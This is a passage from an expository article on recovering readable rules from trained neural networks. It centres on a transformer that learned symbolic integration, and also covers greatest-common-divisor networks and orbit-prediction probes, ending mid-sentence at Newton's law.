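# Extracting a learned rule or concept from a neural network: methods and obstacles

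## What recovering a learned rule means, with symbolic integration as the example

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of instructions. An engineer supplies millions of problems with their answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its own answers come out right. The result is a very long list of numbers. For some tasks people also have a general rule, such as the school method for adding long numbers or the techniques for finding integrals taught in calculus courses. A network that has become good at such a task from examples alone may contain something like the rule. People want to recover a network's rule in readable form so that they know when to trust the network, and sometimes because nobody has found a rule for the task yet.

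Here, a rule is a statement or procedure, short enough for a person to use, that gives the right answer on cases that never appeared in training. A concept is a general idea that groups many cases, such as "integration by parts" or "gravitational force"; a rule is a concept that comes with a way to compute something. A heuristic is weaker because it gives the right answer on some range of inputs but is not guaranteed to work outside it. Extraction means producing a readable rule or concept from a trained network, with evidence that the network itself uses it. The evidence is necessary because anyone can copy integration rules from a textbook without learning how the network integrates.

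The standard illustration comes from *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, in which Lample and Charton (2019) trained a network to integrate formulas using only pairs of functions and their antiderivatives. Today's language models do much harder mathematics, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The network remains a good test case because mathematicians understand integration thoroughly and the network is small by current standards. The public repository *PyTorch original implementation of Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* holds the code, datasets and trained models, so anyone can examine the network.

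### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training starts from random weights. For each example, the network computes an output, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the correct answer, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After enough repetitions, training stops, and the network uses the same weights for every input. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes between an input and its output, change with each input. Weights resemble the text of a program whose variables have no names, and activations resemble the contents of memory while it runs.

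Lample and Charton used a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, here 512 numbers long. Each layer then takes in these vectors and adds its output to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the vector at position i by a learned matrix to get a query qᵢ, and it multiplies the vector at every position j by two other matrices to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It then forms a weighted average of the values,

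Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of a query, and adds the result (after one more matrix) to the vector at position i. Position i therefore receives most from the positions whose keys match its query. In a formula, a head could in this way bring the contents of the bracket after "cos" to the position of "cos". The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works at each position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix.

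The integration network has 6 layers with 8 attention heads each. One stack of layers, the encoder, processes the problem. A second stack, the decoder, produces the answer one token at a time, using the encoded problem and the tokens it has already produced. Lample and Charton tried larger models and saw no improvement.

### Integration as translation

Lample and Charton treated integration like translation from French to English, with formulas in place of sentences. They wrote each formula in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its operands and so needs no brackets. For example, 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2. Each integer takes several tokens, a sign and then the digits.

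Take x cos x. In prefix notation it is four tokens: × x cos x. A student would integrate it by parts, using the rule

∫ u v′ dx = u v − ∫ u′ v dx.

Choose u = x and v′ = cos x. Then u′ = 1 and v = sin x, so

∫ x cos x dx = x sin x − ∫ sin x dx = x sin x + cos x,

up to a constant. Differentiating the answer gives sin x + x cos x − sin x; the two sines cancel and x cos x is left, as it should be. The answer is seven tokens long: + × x sin x cos x. Training used pairs like this one, four tokens in and seven tokens out. The choice of u and v appears nowhere in the pair, and neither does the leftover integral of sin x.

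Training a network of this kind takes tens of millions of pairs, more than any textbook contains, so Lample and Charton generated them in three ways. Each way could produce the pair for x cos x.

The forward method draws a random function and tries to integrate it with SymPy, a computer algebra system. If SymPy fails, the method discards the function. The forward data therefore contain only functions that SymPy can already integrate, and they are slow to generate.

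The backward method randomly generates the answer instead. It might generate x sin x + cos x, differentiate it, simplify the result to x cos x, and store x cos x as the problem and the original function as its answer. Differentiation always works and takes almost no time. But some simple problems have long answers, which random generation almost never produces. For example, the integral of x³ sin x is −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x, which has 15 operators.

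The by-parts method fills that gap. It draws two functions F and G, such as x and sin x, and computes their derivatives, f = 1 and g = cos x. If the collection already contains the integral of fG = sin x, the identity ∫ Fg = FG − ∫ fG gives the integral of x cos x without calling an outside integrator.

The functions in the data have up to 15 operators, integers between −5 and 5 before simplification, and the usual exponentials, logarithms, roots, and trigonometric and hyperbolic functions and their inverses. Mathematicians call such functions elementary. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) defines them as functions built from finitely many of these ingredients by sums, products, roots and composition.

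| Generator | Training pairs | Mean problem length (tokens) | Mean answer length (tokens) | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 | 96.8% | 99.5% |

The accuracies come from held-out tests of 5,000 problems, but not all from the same network. Lample and Charton trained the same architecture on different mixtures of training pairs, and the by-parts figure comes from a network trained on both backward and by-parts pairs. A single network trained on all three kinds scored 89.1%, 98.1% and 97.2% with one answer per problem.

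In the last column, the network gives 50 candidates, and a problem counts as solved if any of them is correct. An outside program finds the correct one by differentiating each candidate and comparing the result with the integrand. The one-answer column is therefore the better guide for anyone looking for a rule inside the network, because the 50-candidate results depend partly on checking done outside it.

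In the headline result from 2019, the network solved 98.4% of 500 backward problems with one answer each, compared with 84.0% for Mathematica with a 30-second limit, 67.4% for Maple and 65.2% for Matlab. The comparison favors the network because the problems came from the same generator as its training data, and its accuracy drops sharply on problems from a generator it was not trained on. Still, the network cannot have memorized the whole problem space, which holds about 10³⁴ expressions, from a training set of about 4 × 10⁷.

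The people involved gave rather different descriptions of what the network had learned. Facebook AI's *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020) announced a system that solves equations "using symbolic reasoning". In later lecture slides, *Problem solving as a translation task*, Charton calls integration "a pure language task", states that "the model has no understanding of maths", and asks whether such networks learn mathematics at all or only statistical shortcuts. Both descriptions fit a network that maps × x cos x to + × x sin x cos x.

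### Three rules that fit the same data

At least three quite different procedures would produce the right answer on every training pair.

One possible rule is what students do: keep a table of known integrals, and use substitution and integration by parts to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. The core of this rule would take perhaps two pages to write down. But it does not settle which technique to try, or which u and v to use, and that is where students get stuck. The most serious attempt to write out these choices as well is Rubi, a public rule-based integrator. *Rule-based integration* (Rich et al., 2018) provides all of Rubi's rules in human-readable form. According to Rubi's wiki, there are over 6,600 of them, organised as a decision tree on the form of the function to integrate. A person could look up that many rules in a book but would not memorise them. Commercial software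 has no neat way to choose either. Maple's integration command tries twelve methods in a fixed order until one succeeds, according to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026). If the integration network does contain a table with techniques, the interesting part to extract would be how it makes these choices.

The second possibility is a complete decision procedure. In the 1830s Joseph Liouville proved that if an elementary function f has an elementary integral at all, the integral has a restricted form:

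∫ f dx = v + c₁ ln u₁ + … + cₙ ln uₙ,

where the c's are constants and v and the u's are built from the ingredients of f. Robert Risch turned this into an algorithm in the late 1960s. It uses the restricted form to reduce integration to algebra, and it involves no guessing. For x cos x, write cos x as the real part of e^(ix) and integrate x e^(ix). The theory implies that any elementary answer must look like p(x) e^(ix) with p a polynomial. Differentiating this and comparing with x e^(ix) gives the equation p′ + i p = x. Its only polynomial solution is p = 1 − ix, and the real part of (1 − ix) e^(ix) is cos x + x sin x. The same steps applied to exp(x²) lead to the equation p′ + 2xp = 1, which has no polynomial solution, and so the algorithm reports that no elementary integral exists.

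That makes Risch's algorithm the closest thing to "the" rule of integration. A complete description of it takes more than 100 pages, as Lample and Charton note, and no existing software implements all of it. The algorithm also cannot handle every case, because it must sometimes decide whether a complicated constant equals zero, and for some classes of expressions no algorithm can do that.

Three facts about the set-up suggest that the network did not learn the algorithm. First, the data contain no function without an elementary integral, so training doesn't reward the ability to detect one, and the network could have learned at most half of the algorithm. Second, a 6-layer network performs only a few sequential steps per token, and every token it produces must be part of the answer, so it can't write out intermediate algebra. Third, prefix notation puts the top operator first. To integrate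 x cos x, the decoder has to produce the "+" first, so it must determine that the answer is a sum before it writes either term. A hundred pages of case distinctions would be hard to fit in such a network, but these facts don't rule out a compressed form of the algorithm for small cases.

The remaining possibility is that the network recognises patterns that differentiation leaves in a formula. This was Lample and Charton's motivation for trying the task. They note that a function of the form y y′ (y² + 1)^(−1/2) suggests an integral containing √(y² + 1), because the derivative of √(y² + 1) has that form. The pattern is easy to spot when y is short and gets harder to spot as y grows. They argue that pattern recognition should therefore help, but do not look inside the network to see whether it does.

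One of their showcase examples fits this story uncomfortably well. The network solved

∫ (16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1) dx = arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²),

on which Mathematica and Matlab both failed. Mathematica succeeds once someone rewrites the expression under the root as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)². So perhaps the network discovered this hidden square. But there is a cheaper route. The numerator integrates term by term to 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². Below it stands a square root containing "+ 1" and −16x⁸, which is minus the square of 4x⁴. That already looks like an arcsine, and a procedure that wraps arcsin around the integrated numerator gets the right answer without ever touching the middle coefficients. Change 204 to 205 and the same procedure would give the same answer, now wrong. Whether the network takes this shortcut is unknown. The example only shows that one correct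 and impressive answer cannot tell the shortcut from the insight.

This kind of shortcut works badly for integration, because changing a single digit of the input can determine whether an elementary integral exists. For example, x/√(x⁴ + 10x² − 96x − 71), a well-known stress test for algebra systems, has an elementary integral, but no longer has one if 71 is changed to 72.

Nobody knows how long the full list of traces would be. It might be a few pages of templates like the one with √(y² + 1), or a huge number of fragments that each cover a small share of cases. The only firm upper limit is the network itself, and a printout of its weights would explain nothing. Its dimensions imply roughly 44 million weights, assuming that its MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream, as is customary.

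Mixtures are also possible, and the way Lample and Charton made the data gives some support to each candidate. The backward pairs are derivatives, so they contain many traces of differentiation, though simplification removes some, as when two sines cancel to leave x cos x. The by-parts pairs come from the textbook identity. The forward pairs come from SymPy's own integrator, which combines several methods. But the network was trained only on the pairs, not on the procedures that produced them.

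### Behaving, representing, computing

The sentence "the network has learned integration by parts" can mean three things, and failing to distinguish them causes a lot of confusion in this field.

It can mean that the network's outputs agree with what integration by parts would give, including on new problems. This can be tested without examining the network's internals. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) gives a small example, in which the rule is that the token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number. The paper tracks how often the network's top prediction breaks this rule. The error starts near 90%, which is chance for a vocabulary of 12 tokens, and stays flat for about 7,500 training steps before dropping to almost zero on held-out data. The loss is already falling during the flat period because the network first learns how frequent each token is. The paper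 concludes that the model "has learned the rule", which is correct as a statement about behaviour. It examines separately how the network implements the rule.

Recovering a rule can also mean finding that the network represents the rule's quantities. Integration by parts produces intermediate results such as v = sin x and the leftover integral ∫ sin x dx. If the network works by parts, we would expect its activations to contain these in a form that a simple readout could detect. For Risch's algorithm, the intermediate results include the coefficients of p. For derivative traces, the relevant quantity might be an inner function y, plus a flag for whether y′ appears next to it. The candidate rules therefore imply different contents for the activations even where they predict the same output. These contents are hard to find because networks can store more properties than they have dimensions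 (superposition), so a single activation value can help represent many properties.

On the strongest reading, the network computes by the rule, deriving the intermediate quantities and then using them to get the answer. A quantity can be present in the activations without affecting the output, so to show that the network uses it, researchers have to change an activation and see whether the output changes as the rule predicts. For example, integrating x cos x by parts leaves sin x to integrate, and integrating x e^x leaves e^x. Suppose researchers found where the network holds the leftover sin x and overwrote it with e^x. If the network integrates by parts, its answer to x cos x should become x sin x − e^x. Getting the specific wrong answer that the rule predicts would be far better evidence than another thousand correct integrals. An extracted rule's faithfulness is the degree to which it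 reproduces what the network does and how it does it.

Reading the stronger claims into a network's behaviour can be badly misleading, as Charton's experiments with greatest common divisors show. He trained one-layer transformers on pairs of integers up to a million together with their greatest common divisor. Accuracy reached 94.6% when the numbers were written in base 30, but only about 61% in base 31. A greatest common divisor does not depend on how the numbers are written, so the network was not using Euclid's algorithm. In base 2, its predictions match 2 raised to the number of zeros that both numbers share at the right-hand end. For example, 60 and 56 are 111100 and 111000 in binary. They share two zeros, so the prediction is 4, which is correct. But 28 and 14, which are 11100 and 1110, share one zero, so the prediction is 2 when the correct answer is 14.

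A network can also obey part of a rule. Charton trained another transformer to diagonalise symmetric 5×5 matrices by outputting their eigenvalues and a matrix of eigenvectors. On 100,000 test matrices it made about 8,000 errors, but the eigenvalues were off by more than 1% in only six cases. In nearly all the failures, the eigenvectors were not quite at right angles to each other. Charton concludes that "some maths have been learned", which seems fair only as a claim about behaviour. The outputs satisfy most of what the spectral theorem requires, but they don't show how the network computes them.

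### What an extraction has to deliver

The first requirement is that a person can read the recovered rule. The weights already describe the network completely and accurately, but a person cannot learn the rule by reading them.

A recovered rule has to be general, meaning that it gives right answers on cases nobody used to find it, and it has to be faithful to the network. These two demands conflict whenever the network is wrong. For the pair 28 and 14, a faithful account of the base-2 network must predict 2, although the greatest common divisor is 14. A reader who wants the correct divisor can use Euclid's algorithm and doesn't need the network. Someone who extracts the correct textbook rule from a flawed network should be worried, because the rule most likely came from the textbook.

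Misreading the network is a particular danger with integration, because everyone who might look inside it already knows integration by parts and will be inclined to find it there. The recovered rule should therefore also be usable by someone who did not already know it. The researcher's sense of having understood the rule is weak evidence of this. A better test is to give the written rule to a person or program with no other knowledge of the task and count how many new problems they solve correctly.

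*PatternMiner* (2026), a system in which language-model agents train small networks on mathematical problems and interpret them, includes a test of this sort. Two agents each had to write a rule about Schubert structure constants, which are whole numbers that arise in a branch of algebra and geometry. The rule had to state which neighbouring values to swap in a permutation to make the constant positive. Both agents had a trained network's predictions. One also had the results of interventions in which the experimenters replaced an attention head's output on one example with its output on another. On 249 unseen pairs of examples, the rule based on predictions alone chose valid swaps for both examples in 174 pairs (70%), while the rule that also drew on the interventions did so in 214 (86%). This is one comparison on one trained network, and it scores the rules against mathematics rather than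 against the network, so it measures their generality but not their faithfulness. Still, it suggests that studying a network's internals can help even someone who only wants a better rule.

Computer algebra has a few more cases where people learned something useful from a trained network. Shafiq and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Peifer and colleagues trained a network to make the choices inside Buchberger's algorithm, a standard method for simplifying systems of polynomial equations. The order of those choices affects only the running time. Manual analysis of the network's choices revealed two preferences that experts had not considered, one of them for pairs that lead to polynomials of low degree. Used as simple heuristics without the network, these preferences beat the earlier strategies in the literature. Judged by usefulness, this is close to the best result one could expect,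 although observing the choices from outside does not establish how the network makes them.

The survey found only one paper that had applied an explanation method to a network for symbolic integration. Barket and colleagues trained transformers to predict whether a given integration method in Maple would work on a given formula, then measured how much each token contributed to the prediction. These measurements mostly explained little. In one case, though, a particular function contributed heavily to the prediction that the method would fail. On inspection, the method could not handle that function, and Maple's hand-written check did not account for this. The analysis therefore identified a limitation of one method, which is far from a rule of integration.

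An easier way to get readable integrals is to build the rules in. *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) trains a transformer only to select the next integration rule, and a symbolic solver applies it. Every step is therefore correct and can be inspected, and the system needs half as many search steps as the program that generated its training data. But the hard part of the textbook method was choosing the technique, and the network still chooses it internally. Shafiq and colleagues make this point about a similar system, whose user can follow the steps but has no explanation of why the network recommended them.

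Researchers were already extracting rules from neural networks successfully in the early 1990s. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a method that inserts expert rules into a network, refines them by training on examples, and extracts the improved rules. Towell and Shavlik had already tested it on problems from molecular biology, and their *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the extracted rules came close to the accuracy of the network. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, started without expert rules. They trained a network called RuleNet to manipulate short strings of symbols. At various points during training they extracted condition-action rules, put them back into the network, and trained it further, which improved both learning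 and generalisation. *The Connectionist Scientist Game* compares this loop to the way scientists form and test hypotheses. Both methods depended on networks designed to be easy to read. Towell and Shavlik's units represented propositions from the expert rules, so each had a name before training started, and RuleNet's architecture had the form of condition-action rules. A transformer has neither named units nor a rule-shaped architecture. It starts from random weights, and no one has assigned a meaning to any of the 512 numbers in its residual stream. Attention also mixes information between positions differently for each input, so a fixed connection no longer corresponds to a fixed condition. Researchers therefore have to find out what the network's variables are before they can read rules off it.

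## Testing from the outside whether the network follows a general rule

Finding a transformer's variables takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the network follows no rule. Researchers can check for a rule first, using only the network's inputs and outputs. A network that follows a general rule should give right answers wherever the rule applies, including on problems that look unlike its training examples. If it fails on those, it may follow a narrower rule, or it may follow the general rule but make mistakes in applying it. Researchers can often distinguish these cases by the pattern of wrong answers.

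### Integration problems from another generator

Lample and Charton ran the simplest test of this kind themselves. They trained networks on different mixtures of problems from their three generators and tested each network on problems from all three. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the network was allowed one answer and, after the slash, when it was allowed 50 candidate answers.

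| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 93.6 / 96.2 | 10.9 / 17.2 | 85.6 / 88.9 |
| Backward | 18.9 / 27.5 | 98.4 / 99.7 | 42.9 / 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 41.6 / 56.1 | 98.2 / 99.7 | 96.8 / 99.5 |
| All three | 89.1 / 94.3 | 98.1 / 99.7 | 97.2 / 99.7 |

The rules of integration are the same whichever program generated the problem, so the networks trained on a single generator cannot be following them in general. The backward-trained network fails on functions like x⁵ sin x, which a student can solve by integrating by parts five times. Lample and Charton attribute the failures to length. Backward problems are long and have short answers, so a network trained on them learns that integration shortens a formula, while forward-trained networks learn that integration lengthens it.

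They argue that this apparent failure to generalise is a consequence of how they made the data, because adding pairs from the other generators repairs it. That is a reasonable answer for a user who wants integrals, but less reassuring for someone who wants a rule. The network had evidently come to depend on the answer being shorter than the problem, which is not true of integration in general. Training on all three kinds of pairs removes that dependence, but nobody knows which other patterns in the combined data the network comes to rely on.

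One result points the other way. The forward-trained network integrated some functions that SymPy could not, although every function in its training data was one that SymPy had solved. An example is

∫ (x² (tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1) dx = x² tan x + x.

Since the derivative of tan x is tan² x + 1, differentiating x² tan x with the product rule gives exactly the first two terms. The network therefore learned something beyond SymPy's method, which fits the idea that it detects traces of differentiation.

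The computer scientist Ernest Davis was the first prominent critic. He called the network "like the worst possible student in a calculus class". *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020) quotes this remark and takes it to mean that the network manages the symbols through sheer repetition. That interpretation is hard to test, but Davis also had a specific objection. Shafiq and colleagues report his point that the training data leave out pairs in which the problem and the answer have roughly equal length. Even a network trained on all three generators could then use length as a cue, since a long problem nearly always comes with a short answer. Shafiq and colleagues also cite an analysis in which up to 74% of the test expressions matched a training expression except for a constant or a sign. If so, the high scores mostly measure how well the network handles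 familiar formulas with different constants or signs.

### Changing one constant

The network does not handle new numbers very well either. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the released network that Lample and Charton had trained on all three generators. They used the simplest functions in the calculus syllabus and tried each with 1,000 pairs of constants, k₁ and k₂, drawn at random up to 100.

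| Function | Correct integral | Failures, one answer | Failures, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | k₁x (ln(k₂x) − 1) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k₁x | (k₁/2) x² | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k₁x⁴² | (k₁/43) x⁴³ | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | (k₁/k₂) exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 15.4% |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | −(k₁/k₂) cos(k₂x) | 29.7% | 6.6% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | (k₁/k₂) sin(k₂x) | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | −(k₁/k₂) ln cos(k₂x) | 24.2% | 13.9% |

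Welleck and colleagues observe that the network succeeds when it only has to copy constants into a template or halve one, and fails when it has to divide one constant by another. These failures could be read as arithmetic errors, meaning that the network has learned that cosine integrates to sine but can't divide. The 50-candidate column partly supports this reading, because the list always included the right coefficient for k₁x⁴².

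The individual errors do not fit this defence well. The network correctly integrated 30 cos(39x) as (10/13) sin(39x), which requires reducing 30/39. For 17 cos(83x), it answered (1/17) sin(83x). The correct answer is (17/83) sin(83x), which only requires copying the two numbers into place, because 17/83 is already in lowest terms. A person who knew the rule but was weak at arithmetic would be unlikely to get the harder calculation right and the easier one wrong.

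Some failures involve sums rather than coefficients. The network integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it answered x²⁰⁵/205, which omits one term and gets the other wrong. A student who knows that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals would not make this mistake. These exponents are much larger than the numbers in ordinary training problems, but the network still integrated each term correctly on its own.

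The network makes stranger errors when it integrates a constant on its own. The integral of −136 is −136x, but the network answered x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. For −104 it answered x² + 2x − (x + 25)², whose derivative is −48. Welleck and colleagues suspect that such roundabout answers make it hard for the network to stick to the simple template. The roundabout answers may come from the backward generator. When the derivative of a random formula happens to simplify to a constant, the stored pair trains the network to answer a constant with a complicated formula.

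Welleck and colleagues also modified validation problems that the network had solved. When they multiplied these problems by a constant, the network failed on 16.3% of them when allowed one answer and on 5.4% when allowed 50. When they added eˣ instead, the failure rates were 3.3% and 0.9%. They then wrote a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates problems and keeps those on which the network fails. It found, for example, that the network solves 2x⁴² + 21 but gets 2x⁴² + 22 wrong. Because this search is designed to find failures, it shows that they lie close to solved problems but doesn't measure how common they are. The percentages above do, because they come from random sampling. If anything, they are slightly too low, because Welleck and colleagues counted a problem as solved whenever the checking program ran out of time.

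These tests are five years old, and the network is older. Shafiq and colleagues describe no newer test of this kind on the network in their 2026 survey, and they note that the field still has no agreed benchmark for symbolic integration. Rubi's collection of more than 72,000 problems could serve as one, since Rubi's developers did not draw it from Lample and Charton's generators.

The outside tests rule out the hypothesis that the network has the textbook rules and applies them wherever they apply. The network may instead use a large set of templates with unreliable constants. Anyone who tries to describe those templates faithfully will have to explain why 17 cos(83x) produces 1/17.

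### Scores for single tokens

Finding out which parts of the input the output depends on takes less work. *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (Barket, England and colleagues, 2024) does this for transformers that predict whether an integration method in Maple will work. Maple has hand-written checks, called guards, for four of the methods, and the transformers outperformed all four. The Trager method could solve only 15.9% of the formulas that its guard let through, compared with 92.2% of those that the transformer let through.

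To see what the transformers relied on, Barket and colleagues used layer integrated gradients. The method needs access to the network's gradients, but it still treats the network as a single function F from input to output. It compares the input x with a neutral baseline input b and moves from b to x in small steps, here 50. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to every number in the input. The score of the i-th number is

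(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα,

and adding up the scores of all the numbers in a token's vector gives the score of the token. The scores of all tokens together add up to F(x) − F(b), so the method divides the prediction among the tokens like a bill.

The absolute value was the only function that clearly stood out, and it counted against Maple's Risch method. Experts found this sensible, because Risch's algorithm handles elementary functions and nobody has proved that it works with absolute values.

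That is useful to know, but it falls well short of a rule. The other scores were harder to interpret, and scores for single tokens don't show how the parts of a formula fit together, which usually determines whether it has an elementary integral. The function x exp(x²) has the elementary integral exp(x²)/2, but exp(x²) has none. The factor x matters because it is half the derivative of x². A perfect classifier would respond to that relation, but its token scores would show only a positive number for "x". In x² exp(x²), which has no elementary integral, the extra factor would get a negative number. Only a reader who already knows the theory could guess the relation from these numbers. Barket and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a tool that analyses groups of tokens, and that an expert had to confirm even the finding about absolute values.

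For some of Maple's guards, rejecting a formula amounts to a mathematical proof that the method will fail. These guards are therefore genuine rules that anyone can read, although they predict far worse than the transformer.

### Greatest common divisors: a rule read off the outputs

Outside testing can reveal the pattern behind a network's failures as well as find them. Charton trained transformers to compute greatest common divisors, and their accuracy depended on the base in which he wrote the numbers. Their mistakes were so regular that he could describe them in a few sentences. According to his *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), a network gradually learns a list of divisors, starting with products of the primes that divide the base. Later in training, a few other small primes may join the list. For any pair of numbers, the network predicts the largest divisor on its list that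 they share.

The greatest common divisor of 1,344 and 5,880 (in base 10) is 168, or 2³ × 3 × 7. Euclid's algorithm finds it by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainder: 5,880 divided by 1,344 leaves 504, 1,344 divided by 504 leaves 336, 504 divided by 336 leaves 168, and 168 divides 336 exactly. A network whose list contains only products of 2 and 5 should answer 8, because 16 does not divide 5,880 and 5 does not divide 1,344. If 3 later joins the list, the answer should change to 24, and it becomes correct only once the network has also learned 7.

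The prime factors of the base come first because divisibility by their powers depends only on a number's last few digits. In base 10, the last three digits determine whether a number is divisible by 8, while divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits.

The rule also accounts for the accuracies of about 61% in base 31 and 94.6% in base 30, which otherwise look arbitrary. For two random integers, the chance that the greatest common divisor equals k is 6/(π²k²). A network is right whenever the true divisor is on its list, so its accuracy should be the sum of these chances over the list. In base 31 the list is 1, 31, 31² and so on, and nearly all of the sum comes from k = 1, which gives 6/π² or about 61%. In base 30 the list contains all products of 2, 3 and 5, and the sum is

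(6/π²) × 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 ≈ 95.0%,

where each fraction is 1/(1 − 1/p²) for one of the three primes.

Networks learn primes that don't divide the base late and suddenly, which researchers call grokking. With bases 625 and 4000, Charton's networks learned the products of the base's divisors within 5 and 15 epochs (rounds of training), but took 600 epochs to learn the additional primes 2 and 3. In base 2023, which is 7 × 17², grokking raised accuracy from 63% to 91%. A network can reach high accuracy while getting only a few divisors right, because small divisors are so common among random pairs. *Learning the greatest common divisor* reports that networks with large bases got fewer than 30 different divisors right.

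The distribution of training examples also affects what the networks learn. When Charton made large divisors less rare, by choosing pairs so that a divisor k appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k², the networks learned additional primes in 9 of 35 bases.

This is the best result that testing from the outside has produced on any of the tasks here. The rule is short, it predicts which wrong answer the network will give, and it did not come from a textbook. The rule doesn't describe how the network detects that 8 divides a number, and no amount of further input-output testing would settle that. The task was also unusually convenient, because each answer is a single whole number and wrong answers can be counted. An integration network's errors are formulas, and there is no obvious way to tabulate them so that a pattern shows.

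### Planetary orbits: accurate predictions and no law of gravity

Planetary motion is a case where the rule is already agreed on. Johannes Kepler found that planets move on ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton found the force that causes this motion, and his law also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

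Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems reached an R² above 0.9999. R² measures the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction captures, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

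In Newtonian mechanics, the future of an orbit depends on the masses and the relative positions and velocities, which together make up the state. To test whether the network uses the state, Vafa and colleagues devised what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it does not look at activations. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data leave the choice open. A network that has organised its knowledge around the state should generalise in terms of the state after a little extra training on a new task.

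A toy example makes the procedure clearer. An agent stands on a line with five positions, starts at position 1, and moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays (S). The sequences RRL and RSS both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to continue such sequences. Then they gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on 100 sequences with their labels. A network that keeps track of positions should now give RRL and RSS the same label, whatever it is. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. Write φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to and m_D(x) for the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset D, and let 1(a, b) equal 1 when a and b agree and 0 otherwise. Two averages over pairs of sequences and over datasets summarise the outcome:

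R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ],

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ].

R-IB is high if the network treats sequences with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats sequences with different states differently. Both are needed because a network that always predicts 0 treats same-state sequences alike without distinguishing between states. The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although its top prediction was always a legal move. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

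Orbits have continuous states, so equality has to give way to similarity. For two inputs, Vafa and colleagues define

I(x, x′) = − min over h of E_D[ ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′)) ],

where ℓ measures error and h is a function that tries to predict one output from the other. For the orbits they set h to the identity and ℓ to the squared difference, so I is high when the network's predictions for x and x′ stay close together across all the datasets. They calculate the same quantity, I*, for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The final score is the average of I over all pairs for which the oracle's value lies in a given range:

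IB(s₁, s₂) = E[ I(x, x′) | s₁ ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ s₂ ].

If the network generalises as the oracle does, plotting the network's results against the oracle's gives a diagonal line. The orbit network's plot was far from diagonal. The network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

A network can score poorly on this test and still have learned a good deal about the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on networks trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces, and the scores were again poor. Yet when they fine-tuned a transformer to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an identical transformer that had not first been trained on Othello games. The low scores seem to arise because the networks were trained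 only to predict the next move, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawings often had mistakes but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves.

### Symbolic regression and the five laws

Vafa and colleagues also tested for Newton's law directly. The law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

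F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

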